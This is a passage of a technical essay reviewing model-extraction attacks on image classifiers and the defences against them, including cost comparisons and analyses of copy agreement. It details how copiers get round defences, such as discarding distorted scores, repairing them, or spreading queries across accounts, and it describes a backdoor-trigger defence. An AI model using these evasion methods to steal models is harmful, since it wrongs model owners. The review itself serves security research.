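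This weakens their claim about data and strengthens their claim about labels. If a few thousand labelled photographs and a free backbone are enough to make a good copy, they are probably enough to make a good classifier when the labels come from any other source. The owner of an easily copied classifier may have had little to lose, because a rival could have built the same thing without copying it for a similar sum.

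### Why unrelated images can help at all

One result seems to contradict this argument. An attacker had only 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 1%, and filled the rest of a 50,000-query budget with photographs of house numbers. The copy reached 75.33%, nearly matching the baseline attacker with 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images. The victim's answers to the house-number photographs helped the copy recognise cats and trucks, even though the photographs contained neither.

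Shafran and colleagues explain this with a toy classifier whose inputs are points (x, y). It puts points above the line y = αx in one class and points below it in the other. The relevant inputs all have x between 20 and 80, but the attacker doesn't know this. A query near x = 5 is as informative about α as one near x = 50, because the same line separates the classes everywhere. The only unknown is α, and Shafran and colleagues count two data points as enough to find it.

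Now suppose that the boundary follows a different line below x = 20 and another above x = 80, each with its own slope and intercept. The attacker has to find 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 numbers, which takes at least six points. Two such lines on each side raise this to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 numbers and at least ten points. A real attacker would need more queries, because a label shows only which side of the line a point is on. The boundary between 20 and 80 is unchanged, but the attacker must now query the whole range of x, and queries outside 20 to 80 no longer help locate the boundary inside it.

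To test this on real networks, they altered the victims so that unrelated queries would reveal nothing about the task. The altered victim halves all its scores to lower its confidence, then checks its highest probability. If that probability is above a threshold, the victim returns its ordinary answer. Otherwise it treats the input as unrelated and returns a false answer.

The false answers have to look real and be consistent, or an attacker could learn to ignore them. Shafran and colleagues grouped the training examples of each class into five clusters and assigned each cluster to a different, wrong class. An unrelated query goes to the nearest cluster, and the victim returns scores drawn from a statistical model of how it normally scores that cluster's wrong class. Similar queries therefore get similar answers, and the attacker sees smooth class boundaries unrelated to the task.

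Copies of the altered victims were much less accurate. For attackers with little in-distribution data, the extra queries lost most of their benefit, and in some settings the copy did worse than one trained without those queries. The same happened with classifiers for indoor scenes, bird species and everyday objects when the extra queries came from ImageNet. The effect was weaker on MNLI, where Wikipedia sentences and even strings of random words share much of their vocabulary with the real inputs.

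The experiment shows that unrelated queries work only if the victim's behaviour on them reflects its behaviour on the task. But with ordinary victims it often does, as the results with house numbers show, and an attacker can exploit this. The alteration also cut the victim's own accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 84.1% at a threshold of 90%, and to 60.4% at a threshold of 95%. At the higher threshold, about 40% of in-distribution images also received false answers, which may explain some of the harm to the copies. Shafran and colleagues offer the altered victim as a measuring tool and don't recommend it as a defence.

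Their estimate of how rarely a blind attacker finds a useful input is less convincing. They counted a random image as useful if the victim classified it with more than 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, only 0.00001% of random images qualified when the scores were halved, compared with 59% with ordinary scores. Because this one setting changes the result so much, the measure reflects the victim's confidence more than how useful an image would be to a copier.

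### What a label costs

Copying makes financial sense only if it costs less than building the classifier. Shafran and colleagues write this as nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c). For the attacker, nₐ is the number of queries, pₐ is the price of each answer and cₐ is the cost of obtaining each input. For the owner, n is the number of training examples, p is the price of each label and c is the cost of collecting each example. They leave out computing costs.

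Their example is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images including the test set. They treat the images as free, since anyone can collect photographs of cats and trucks from the web. At 2024 prices, labelling them would cost $2,000 with Google or $2,400 with Amazon.

An attacker without any photographs can copy the classifier through data-free model extraction, which trains a network to generate artificial images on which the classifier and the copy disagree. This takes about 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than about $0.00012 ($2,400 / 20 million). An attacker who sends 3,000 real images, or 5% of the data, breaks even at $0.80 a query ($2,400 / 3,000).

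The second calculation overstates the copier's savings. Shafran and colleagues call a 5% attack workable, but on CIFAR-10 even 10% of the data produced a copy 16 points worse than the victim. Five percent was enough only on easier tasks, such as reading house numbers. The calculation therefore compares the $0.80 price of a poor copy with the price of labels for a good classifier. A rival willing to accept a poor classifier could also save money by labelling only 3,000 images.

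A comparison at today's prices should therefore use the cost per label. Amazon's price of $0.001 per image for ordinary image recognition is a reasonable stand-in for the cost of the victim's labels.

Human labels cost far more. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing* lists a charge for each image plus a payment to each worker, and recommends using several workers per image to reduce errors. The lowest payment for an image-classification task in AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* is 1.2 cents. AWS's price page for *Amazon Augmented AI*, a related service in which people review a model's answers, gives an example with three workers at that rate and a fee of 3 cents per item. On those terms, a label costs 6.6 cents.

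A general multimodal model, which takes images and text together and answers in words, is a third source of labels. Providers bill for these models by the token, a small unit of text or image data. Suppose an image takes 1,120 tokens, the instructions and a list of ten classes take 80, and the answer takes 20 with no lengthy reasoning. At the rates in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, a label from Gemini 3.8 Flash costs just under $0.001 until the end of 2026, and twice that afterwards. A label from the larger Gemini 4 Neon costs about $0.004. The figure of 1,120 tokens is a cautious assumption, since one Google service counts as few as 258 per image.

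| Source of labels | Price per label | 5,000 labels | 60,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's API, at Amazon's rate | $0.001 | $5 | $60 |
| Three crowd workers | $0.066 | $330 | $3,960 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.001 | $5 | $59 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $0.004 | $20 | $234 |

Even with AWS's volume discounts, sending the attack's 20 million queries in one month would cost $13,200, more than three times the $3,960 the crowd workers would charge to label all of CIFAR-10. The attack would break even with the crowd workers at $0.0002 a query and with Gemini 3.8 Flash at about $0.000003.

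In a small attack of 5,000 images, a copier saves 98% of what crowd workers would charge for the labels, but that is only $325, which few businesses would notice. The owner could also remove the saving by charging more than 6.6 cents a query, if customers would pay that. Compared with using Gemini 3.8 Flash, the copier saves nothing. For everyday photographs, the victim is therefore worth copying only if its labels are better than a general model's.

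General-purpose models are often less accurate than classifiers trained for a task, though the margin depends on the task. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 31,250 ImageNet photographs in 625 classes. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled 76.4% of them correctly, compared with 90.1% for the best classifier trained for the task. After human annotators corrected the dataset's labels, GPT-4o's score rose to 82.4%, while the trained classifier's was almost unchanged at 90.0%. Faults in the original labels had therefore accounted for more than a third of the gap.

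GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and its successors probably do better, but an attacker doesn't need to pay for any of them. Anyone can download Google's SigLIP 2, which matches images with text, and label photographs on their own computer for the price of the electricity. SigLIP 2 scored 87.1% on the corrected labels without any training on ImageNet's own labels. A classifier of everyday objects therefore has to be very good before its answers are worth stealing.

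### Labels that need experts

The labelling argument is weakest where good labels are scarce. Shafran and colleagues concede this for medicine, where both images and labels are likely to be expensive.

A task that requires specialist knowledge isn't always too hard for a general model. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) tested models on identifying saints in Christian art. General multimodal models mostly beat conventional classifiers trained for the purpose. But on one collection, made up of images from Wikidata, the best model of any kind was right only 66.29% of the time. Someone who had built a classifier that was right 90% of the time on those pictures would be selling more accurate labels than any general model in the study could supply.

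A medical experiment comes close to that situation. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied RadFormer, a classifier that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images. RadFormer was trained on 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker had none of these images, and instead sent RadFormer 5,000 frames from 64 public ultrasound videos and received only the top-1 label for each.

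The attacker held about 15,800 frames, so two thirds of them had no label from the victim. To use those as well, Raj and colleagues first trained a model on the labelled frames alone, then trained a second model on all the frames. The second model learned from the victim's labels where they existed. For the other frames, it learned from the first model's predictions, blended with those of a running average of the second model itself. The method discards predictions in which the first model has little confidence, and it needs no extra queries.

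| | Accuracy | Share of cancers found | Share of healthy or benign cases cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFormer (victim) | 90.16 | 92.86 | 90.00 |
| Best copy | 77.05 | 90.00 | 76.00 |
| Same network, labelled frames only | 71.31 | 78.57 | 81.25 |
| Radiologist A | 70.00 | 70.70 | 87.30 |
| Radiologist B | 68.30 | 73.20 | 81.10 |

The radiologists' results, which come from an earlier study, are the main difficulty for the labelling argument. A rival who paid these two specialists to label the frames would have received worse labels than RadFormer's, at a far higher price. A specialist would also need 83 hours to label 5,000 images at one minute each. In this case, a labelling service may be unable to match the API's labels at any price.

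The copy was 13 points less accurate than the victim, RadFormer, and raised many more false alarms. Raj and colleagues stress that it beat the radiologists, but the reported accuracies suggest a test set of about 122 images, so its seven-point lead would be only eight or nine images. Simpler attacks on RadFormer produced copies that were between 62% and 71% accurate, and a hospital that could buy access to the original would have little reason to prefer any of these copies.

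The design also leaves open how much the API contributed. The public videos were already labelled, 32 as malignant and 32 as not. Raj and colleagues deliberately ignored these labels, as an attacker with unlabelled scans would have to. Training a model on the free labels would have shown whether RadFormer's predictions were worth paying for. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that expert labels can leak through an API, but not that the copier needed them.

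### Images made to order

Shafran and colleagues also expect an attacker to lack suitable images. The only image generator in their experiments is the data-free method, which uses 20 million queries and starts with no information about what the classes look like. Text-to-image generators have made the assumption that attackers lack suitable images out of date. Wang and colleagues used images from such generators to copy an indoor-scene classifier to within three points of its accuracy, though they also used the victim's backbone and confidence scores. At Amazon's rate, their 10,000 queries would cost $10, against $13,200 for the data-free method's 20 million.

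So in-distribution data, which Shafran and colleagues treat as the attacker's scarcest resource, is no longer scarce for any class that an image generator can produce. Their argument about labels holds up better. A picture generated from the prompt "a photograph of a bakery" comes with a label, so Wang and colleagues' attacker queries the victim only about pictures whose labels are doubtful. The victim still serves as a labelling service, but for fewer pictures. An honest rival can generate the same pictures and have crowd workers label the doubtful ones, at $660 for 10,000.

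Generators are less likely to help where the victim's labels are most valuable. One trained on few gallbladder scans is unlikely to produce convincing tumours, and a non-specialist couldn't tell whether it had. But an attacker may not need convincing scans. In *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025), an attacker with no access to data like the victim's copies a model that writes radiology reports. The attacker alters images to make them more like medical ones and uses a second model to enrich the reports that come back. The victim model writes text instead of choosing a class, so the result may not apply to classifiers, but it suggests that a shortage of medical images is a weaker barrier than Shafran and colleagues assumed.

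## The case that an owner can keep the accuracy and still hinder copying

Strong public backbones and cheap queries help the copier, but the owner still decides what each query returns. A customer usually acts on answers one at a time, while a copier trains a model on thousands of them. Defenders try to exploit this difference by altering answers so that each one stays useful but a model trained on them performs poorly. For example, if a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a sparrow, the owner could report 55%. A customer who only wants the label still gets "sparrow", but a model trained on the scores learns to place the photograph too close to a class boundary.

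If altering the API's answers worked well, an owner could use the most accurate backbone available and still have a classifier that is hard to copy. Whether it does depends on how much less useful the altered answers are to customers and how easily a copier can get around the alterations.

### Weighing the user's loss against the attacker's

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) formalise the trade-off in a framework called Model Privacy. The owner of a model f answers each query Xᵢ with Ỹᵢ, which may differ from the model's actual output f(Xᵢ).

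The user's loss is the average difference between the classifier's unaltered answers and the answers honest users get, E[(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(Xᵢ), Ỹᵢ)], where ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. If the API returns only labels, this loss is the share of labels that the owner has changed.

The attacker's loss is the expected difference between f and the copy f̂ₙ that the attacker builds from n queries. Since the owner may not know the attacker's methods, the framework assumes that the attacker chooses the query strategy and training method that minimize the worst-case loss: inf over attacks, sup over f, of E[ℓ(f, f̂ₙ)]. A good defence makes this loss large while keeping the user's loss below a limit set by the owner. Without the limit, the owner could prevent copying by returning pure noise, but the API would be useless to customers. For labels, both losses are rates of disagreement with the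 owner's model, so the framework measures agreement with that model more than accuracy.

Most of the theorems assume that honest users and attackers draw their queries from the same distribution, and that this distribution covers the whole range of possible inputs. The owner therefore can't tell attackers from honest users by their queries. The theorems also assume that the attacker sends all the queries in one batch, so the owner can look at every query before answering any. A real API usually answers each query as it arrives, and Wang, Yang and Ding leave the best defence for that case as an open problem.

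One of their theorems shows that, for a two-class linear classifier that returns only labels, flipping labels at random is essentially useless as a defence if the owner flips fewer than half of them. The copy's disagreement with the original still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, just as it would with no defence. For example, suppose a classifier uses one feature, on which birds are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and calls anything below 5 a sparrow and anything above 5 a finch. If the owner flips 10% of the labels at random, nine in ten birds below 5 are still labelled sparrows, so the cutoff that best fits the answers is still 5.

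If the owner instead moves the cutoff to 5.5, 5% of birds get a different label. More queries bring the copier's estimate closer to 5.5, so the copy keeps labeling those 5% differently from the original.

But customers get the wrong answer for the same 5%. The copier ends up with the classifier that the owner actually sells, which is all a rival needs. In the theorem, too, the attacker's loss is only of the same order as the user's. Wang, Yang and Ding similarly prove that if an attacker estimates a smooth numerical function by averaging the answers to the most similar queries, no defence can raise the attacker's loss beyond the order of the user's.

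An owner can do much better against an attacker who fits polynomials. The owner adds errors that look like a polynomial of higher degree than the real one. The attacker's procedure for choosing a degree then picks one that is too high, and the fitted curve is badly wrong. As the number of queries grows, the ratio of the attacker's loss to the user's can grow without limit. This defence works because the owner knows how the attacker will learn, which an owner selling to the public normally doesn't.

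### Shifting every score towards one class

For classifiers that return scores, Wang, Yang and Ding propose a defence called Misleading Shift. The owner finds the class that the classifier predicts most often for a user's queries, adds a constant δ to the logarithm of that class's probability, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The test of Misleading Shift used a hate-speech classifier built on a language model and trained on Wikipedia comments marked "normal" or "toxic". The attacker put a small network on top of a public sentence encoder and sent between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. With no defence, 1,000 queries were enough for a copy with 85% accuracy. Randomly shuffling the scores in some answers barely hindered the attacker. With Misleading Shift, the copy put nearly every comment in the majority class.

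The shift also affects customers. Suppose most comments are normal and δ is 1. If a comment has a 90% chance of being toxic, the shift lowers that to 77% and the label stays the same. A 70% chance falls to 46%, so the comment comes back as "normal". All the new errors are toxic comments labeled "normal", and a customer running a discussion forum may mind these more than the overall error rate suggests.

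A copier could also undo much of the shift. The shift moves the log-odds of every comment by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the comments rank by toxicity. A copier who labelled a few hundred comments by hand could work out where the cutoff should be. The attacker in the experiment didn't try this.

### Answers that train a copy backwards

In *QUEEN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe a defence that treats some queries as more revealing than others. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, they found that a model learned more from examples near the centre of a class than from unusual ones. QUEEN therefore maps the victim's features onto a plane and draws a circle around the centre of each class, with a radius equal to the average distance of the class's training examples from that centre. The owner then tracks how much of each circle a user's queries have covered.

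The owner gives unaltered answers to queries inside a circle until the covered share passes a threshold (20% in the main experiments), then gives false scores to new queries there. For queries outside the circles, the owner alters the scores from the start by pushing the query's features towards the most distant class and stopping just before the label would change.

The false scores are meant to reverse the copy's training. The owner first trains a few small models to imitate a copier's partly trained model. Suppose they give a photograph a probability q of showing a sparrow, while the honest answer is p. Training on p would move the copy from q towards p, so the owner returns 2q − p, which lies equally far from q on the other side. If q is 0.7 and p is 0.8, the owner returns 0.6 and the copy moves away from the right answer. If q is 0.6 and p is 0.9, the formula gives 0.3, and with two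 classes the customer gets the wrong label. (Where the formula gives impossible probabilities, the owner returns valid ones that point in nearly the same direction.)

On CIFAR-10, QUEEN reduced the owner's accuracy from 92.74% to 90.01%. The attacker sent 50,000 unrelated photographs and trained a copy on the scores exactly as returned. QUEEN reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.42% to 10.00%, the level of random guessing among ten classes.

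### Copiers who repair or ignore the scores

That attacker trusted the scores, but *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) considers an adaptive attacker, who first tries to recover the original prediction from the altered one. The attacker can send several slightly changed versions of each image and average the answers, as *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes. An attacker can also train a network to turn altered scores back into the original ones, using examples from the attacker's own models. The simplest option is to discard the scores and keep only the top label.

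Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN and ModelGuard against attackers who knew which defence the owner was using. ModelGuard alters the classifier's scores to maximise the copier's training error, within a limit on how far they can differ from the original scores. The table gives the percentage accuracy of copies of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| What the attacker does with the answers | No defence | ModelGuard | QUEEN |
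|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the scores as given | 87.42 | 74.88 | 10.00 |
| Keeps only the top label | 83.78 | 83.78 | 81.17 |
| Trains a network to repair the scores | 87.42 | 58.17 | 50.24 |
| Estimates the honest scores statistically | 87.42 | 85.16 | 84.24 |

Discarding the scores, which takes no skill or knowledge of the defence, raised the accuracy of the copy of the QUEEN-protected classifier from 10% back to 81%. The statistical method produced an even more accurate copy, so QUEEN lowered the owner's accuracy by 2.7 points and the best attacker's by 3.2.

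ModelGuard's design starts from a limit on how accurately an attacker can repair the altered scores. As Chen and colleagues restate it, for M queries and N classes the expected squared error of the repaired scores is at least (MN/2πe)·exp(2h/MN). Here h is the conditional entropy of the honest scores given the altered ones, which measures how uncertain someone who has seen the altered scores remains about the honest ones. If each set of altered scores could have come from only one set of honest scores, the limit is zero and the attacker can in principle undo the change completely. The owner therefore wants many different sets of honest scores to lead to the same altered scores.

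However, ModelGuard changed only the scores in these tests, not the labels, so an attacker who used only labels did exactly as well as with no defence. Raj and Varma's attacker used only labels, so such a defence would not have changed their results. The copies in Chen and colleagues' tests used older networks, VGG16 and ResNet-50, so the results may understate what a copier with a foundation model could do.

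The defences look better on harder tasks. This table shows the percentage accuracy of the owner's model and of the best copy produced by any attack tested. ModelGuard didn't change the owner's accuracy.

| Task | Owner, no defence or ModelGuard | Owner, QUEEN | Best copy, no defence | Best copy, ModelGuard | Best copy, QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.74 | 90.01 | 87.42 | 85.16 | 84.24 |
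| CIFAR-100 | 76.12 | 74.23 | 66.74 | 59.11 | 58.37 |
| 200 bird species | 82.42 | 80.71 | 80.79 | 76.47 | 70.19 |
| Caltech-256 | 86.84 | 83.16 | 83.57 | 78.34 | 72.44 |

The bird classifier is the best case for the defenders. QUEEN lowered the owner's accuracy by less than two points and the best copier's by more than ten. This widened the owner's lead from 1.6 points to 10.5. Some customers would pay for a difference of that size.

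Tang and colleagues report that ModelGuard resists adaptive attacks much better than earlier defences, with less harm to users. Its advantage was more modest in these tests, which were run by the developers of a competing defence. The best copies of a classifier protected by ModelGuard were two to eight points less accurate than the best copies of an undefended one. Returning only the top label worked about as well, with the best copies within 2.4 points of those made against ModelGuard on every task.

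Accuracy also doesn't capture all the harm to customers when an owner distorts confidence scores. Chen and colleagues assume that users want the full list of scores, but they measure harm to users only by whether the top label is right. A clinic that sends every scan with a score below 80% to a specialist would suffer from distorted scores even if every label were correct. The Model Privacy framework can account for this harm because its measure of the user's loss can include changes to the scores.

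### False labels for unusual inputs

When an API returns only a label, the owner has to change the label to alter the answer, which makes a correct answer wrong. Defenders can reply that the owner should return wrong labels for the kinds of queries customers rarely send. Zhao and colleagues describe one such method, adaptive misinformation, which detects queries unlike the training data and answers them incorrectly.

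In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, this method lowered the accuracy of the owner's classifier by 2.6 points and the best copier's by only half a point. On Caltech-256, the owner again lost 2.6 points and the best copier lost 0.9. The detector evidently wrongly classified some customers' photographs as unusual, while copiers still got enough useful answers. Shafran and colleagues' altered victim model had the same problem, but worse.

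A copier can also avoid unusual inputs. The owner has to give a useful answer to any customer who sends an ordinary photograph of a bird, so a copier who sends the same kind of photograph gets useful training examples. Image generators can now supply such pictures, so the assumption that users and attackers send the same queries is more realistic than it was when most attackers relied on unrelated photographs.

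To address this, QUEEN analyzes each user's queries together, because a copier's queries have to cover every class and most customers' queries don't. But a large customer, such as a wildlife charity sorting a million photographs, would also cover every class and start to receive false scores. A copier could also spread the queries over several accounts, which an owner can only counter by monitoring who is behind them.

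### A copy with a hidden trigger

*HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the copier build an accurate model but plants a weakness in it. The owner keeps the backbone and replaces the head with a "honeypot" head that answers every query. The owner doesn't need to decide which users are suspicious or have the original training data.

The owner trains the honeypot head in 30 rounds of three steps. First, the owner imitates a copier by training a small model on the honeypot head's answers to 5,000 web images. The owner then searches for a small coloured patch that makes this model predict one chosen class whatever else is in the picture. Finally, the owner adjusts the honeypot head so that it agrees with the original head on ordinary images but predicts the chosen class when the patch is present. After the last round, a model trained on the head's answers to ordinary images also learns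 to predict the chosen class when the patch is present, even though the copier never sees the patch.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tried this with ResNet-34 victims and 30,000 ImageNet queries. Copies made with Knockoff Nets were only 0.7 to 4.2 points less accurate than copies of the undefended classifiers, but they predicted the chosen class for 59% to 86% of images when the researchers added the patch. The method also had success rates of 79% to 92% against an attacker who used only top-1 labels. This is an advantage over defences that distort only the scores. A common method of detecting such triggers failed, as did one of removing them.

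HoneypotNet therefore hardly hinders copying. It lets the owner recognise the copy afterwards, as a watermark does, or sabotage it by sending it pictures with the patch. A copy kept for private use would probably never receive such a picture.

How much the defence harms honest users is less clear. Wang, Gu and colleagues say it doesn't make the classifier less useful, but their main evidence is that the copies remain accurate. They report the protected classifier's own accuracy only in an experiment on patch sizes with CIFAR-10. The training also teaches the honeypot head, which customers use, to respond to the patch. Anyone who discovered the patch might be able to fool the owner's service with it.

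### Two adapters that disagree

Only one of these defences was designed for LoRA classifiers. Wang and colleagues, who developed the StolenLoRA attack, suggest training two adapters for the same backbone and picking one at random to answer each query. Training minimises L(A) + L(B) − λ·KL(A‖B), where L(A) and L(B) are the adapters' errors on the task and KL(A‖B) measures how much their predictions differ. A larger λ makes the adapters disagree more, so a copier gets less consistent answers.

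They tested the defence on the classifier for 200 bird species, with 10,000 queries. When the copier used the same backbone as the victim, the defence cut the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 70.90% to 20.78%. A simple version of StolenLoRA, which queries the victim with generated bird pictures without selecting among them, lost 22.95 points. The full version, which queries only doubtful pictures and corrects its labels as it goes, lost 9.63 points and still produced a copy that was about 64% accurate. With a different backbone, the full version lost 14.34 points.

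Wang and colleagues credit the full attack's resilience to its choice of queries and its corrected labels. The pictures probably helped too, since even the simple version of the attack lost less than half as much as Knockoff Nets, which used general web images. The two adapters had both learned to classify birds correctly, so their predictions could differ more on images of other things.

A copier who suspected the defence could send each picture several times and average the answers. The owner could then always use the same adapter for the same picture, but a slightly cropped version might still reach the other adapter. Wang and colleagues call the defence preliminary and don't test it against such a copier. They plot the owner's accuracy against the copy's but don't state how much accuracy the owner gave up for these reductions.

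Accuracy also limits how often the adapters can disagree. Two adapters that are each 88% accurate, like the undefended bird classifier, must give the same label to at least 76% of test photographs. At 97% accuracy, they must agree on at least 94%. The more accurate the owner's classifier is, the less this defence can confuse a copier who sends pictures like those customers send.

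## Whether shared pretraining or higher accuracy explains the easier copying

Two accurate models have to agree on most inputs, whether or not one learned from the other. This limits the two-adapter defence and complicates Raj and Varma's evidence. Their foundation-model victims used backbones that a copier could also download, but these victims were the most accurate ones too, and either fact could have raised agreement between copy and victim.

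The two explanations lead to different advice. If shared pretraining is the cause, an owner could keep the accuracy and hinder copying by using a backbone that copiers don't have. If accuracy is the cause, any classifier that improves will agree more with its copies, however the owner built it. Part of the apparent loss of secrecy would come from both models getting the same answers right.

### Copies learn correct answers better than mistakes

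Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, argue that higher accuracy explains the easier copying. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a small network called SimpleNet, a ResNet-34 trained from scratch and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. They ran 180 attacks against each, combining three designs for the copy, three sources of images, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The copier received only top-1 labels.

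The table shows the copies that had the same design as their victim and learned from 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. All figures are percentages.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Agreement | Victim's correct answers reproduced | Victim's mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76 | 90.61 | 94.83 | 43.57 |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61 | 93.50 | 98.44 | 21.13 |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 97.14 | 96.84 | 98.18 | 51.40 |

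The last two columns show why agreement follows accuracy so closely. If the victim's accuracy is a, and the copy reproduces a share r of its correct answers and a share w of its mistakes, agreement is a·r + (1 − a)·w. Suppose r is 98% and w is 40%. Agreement is then 86.4% for a victim with 80% accuracy and 96.3% for one with 97% accuracy. It rises because the second victim gives more correct answers, which are easier to copy, even though the copier is no better at reproducing either correct answers or mistakes.

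A copy can agree with its victim more often than the victim is correct, although Oliynyk and colleagues describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on agreement. Their ResNet-34 copy of SimpleNet agreed with it on 91.95% of images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. The two models gave the same wrong answer on 1.60% of images, which more than offset the 1.41% that SimpleNet classified correctly and the copy did not.

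Earlier work had found parts of this pattern. In experiments for *HODA* (2021), a method of detecting extraction, copies agreed with their victims far more often on inputs the victims got right, and agreement fell as inputs got harder. *Pareto-Secure Machine Learning (PSML)* (2023) concluded that its defence could reduce agreement by much only if the victim were less accurate, because any two accurate models must agree on a minimum share of inputs.

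The copies reproduced a low share of the victims' mistakes partly because the 45,000 images used to train them came from the victims' own training set. A trained network usually labels nearly all of its training images correctly, so the copier saw few mistakes to learn from. Oliynyk and colleagues also tried CINIC-10, a harder collection with the same ten classes. From their figures, ResNet-18 copies trained on CIFAR-10 images reproduced 23%, 30% and 44% of the three victims' mistakes, and those trained on CINIC-10 reproduced 43%, 43% and 47%. Agreement still rose with the victim's accuracy, from 87.83% to 91.76%.

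A more serious problem is that the effects of accuracy and shared pretraining can't be separated here either. The ResNet copies all started from ImageNet weights, and the most accurate victim was the only one that shared this pretraining. When the same kind of copy was made of the two ResNet-34 victims, it reproduced 21% of the less accurate victim's mistakes and 51% of the more accurate one's. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the shared training method explains this difference. But a more accurate victim makes fewer mistakes, and those are likely to be on images that confuse most networks. The two copies shared a similar number of mistakes with their victims, about 135 and 147 out of 10,000 test images.

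SimpleNet copies provide a better test because they had no pretraining. Trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, they agreed with the three victims on 90.61%, 91.41% and 90.33% of test images. The victim with 97% accuracy was the hardest to copy, by a small margin. All three copies were about 90% accurate, so their own ability limited how often they agreed with the victims. A more accurate victim raises agreement only when the copy is good enough to match it.

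With artificial images, the pretrained victim was instead the hardest to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of the ten classes. SimpleNet copies trained on 45,000 of these pictures agreed with the two victims trained from scratch on about 68% of test images, but with the pretrained victim on only 51.01%. Even ResNet-18 copies, which were pretrained on ImageNet like that victim, agreed with it least, on 74.00% of test images compared with 78.78% for the SimpleNet victim.

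Neither explanation predicts this, since the pretrained victim was both the most accurate and the closest to the copier. One possible reason is that the pretrained victim labelled 96.78% of the generated pictures with the intended class, so the copier learned little from its answers beyond what was already in the prompts. SimpleNet gave a different label to more than one picture in nine, and the copier could learn something about SimpleNet's decision boundaries from each of those answers.

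### How much agreement accuracy predicts

Researchers who compare classifiers often subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group shapes, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and whose errors are unrelated. They will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of items. Raw agreement between two good classifiers therefore mostly reflects their accuracy.

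For classifiers with K classes, the calculation also has to allow for two models making different mistakes about the same input. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that ignoring the number of options amounts to assuming that all wrong answers coincide. If the victim's accuracy is a, the copy's is b, their errors are independent and each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong classes, expected agreement is

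ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1).

The first term covers inputs that both models get right, and the second covers inputs on which both happen to predict the same wrong class.

Raj and Varma did not make this adjustment, but it can be calculated from their published figures. For the linear-probed ResNet-18 and its ViT-L/16 copy on CIFAR-10, the formula gives 0.8074 × 0.8297 + (0.1926 × 0.1703)/9, or about 67.4%. Measured agreement was 73.20%, 5.8 points higher. The last column of the table divides this excess by the largest excess possible, 100 − 67.4 = 32.6 points, to give an adjusted agreement of 0.18. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected from the two models' accuracies, and 1 means complete agreement.

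| Victim's backbone | Expected agreement (%) | Measured agreement (%) | Excess (points) | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.4 | 73.20 | 5.8 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.1 | 77.85 | 4.7 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.5 | 71.56 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.3 | 75.39 | 4.1 | 0.14 |
| ViT-S/16 | 78.3 | 82.31 | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| ViT-B/16 | 88.3 | 91.10 | 2.8 | 0.24 |
| ViT-L/16 | 92.3 | 94.28 | 2.0 | 0.26 |

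In Raj and Varma's main comparison, agreement between victim and copy is 21 points higher for ViT-L/16 than for ResNet-18. The accuracies of the victims and copies alone predict a rise of about 25 points. Accuracy can therefore account for the whole rise on this task without a direct effect of shared pretraining, although shared pretraining may have helped make the copies accurate.

The adjusted figures rise slightly for the two largest transformers, which would fit an additional effect of pretraining. But Raj and Varma ran the ViT-L/16 pairing twice, and in their second set of results the copy was 96.55% accurate and agreement was 94.68%, which gives an adjusted agreement of only 0.07. When a copy and its victim are both nearly perfect, a small change in accuracy or agreement can change the adjusted value greatly.

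The formula is also only a rough baseline, because the errors of two classifiers are never independent. Almost any network may mistake a blurred photograph of a cat for a dog, so two models trained separately on the true labels would still score above 0. Some of the excess in the table therefore comes from images that are hard for any classifier, and measuring how much would require a comparison with independently trained models.

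A large difference in accuracy between victim and copy also caps the adjusted agreement, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains for a closely related measure. On Caltech-256, the ViT-L/16 victim was 94.13% accurate and its copy 62.83%, so they could agree on at most 68.7% of images. Their adjusted agreement was 0.09, with a cap of 0.23. For ResNet-18 it was 0.21, with a cap of 0.70. The ResNet looks easier to copy by adjusted agreement alone, but the transformer looks easier by the share of the cap reached, which was about 40% for the ViT-L/16 pair and 30% for the ResNet pair.

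The adjustment therefore shows that accuracy can account for the rise on CIFAR-10, but it can't rule out that pretraining also contributes on the harder tasks. It also treats the copy's accuracy as given, even though a good backbone helps make a copy accurate. Separating the two causes requires experiments that change the backbone while keeping the victim's accuracy fixed.

### The same victim with different copiers

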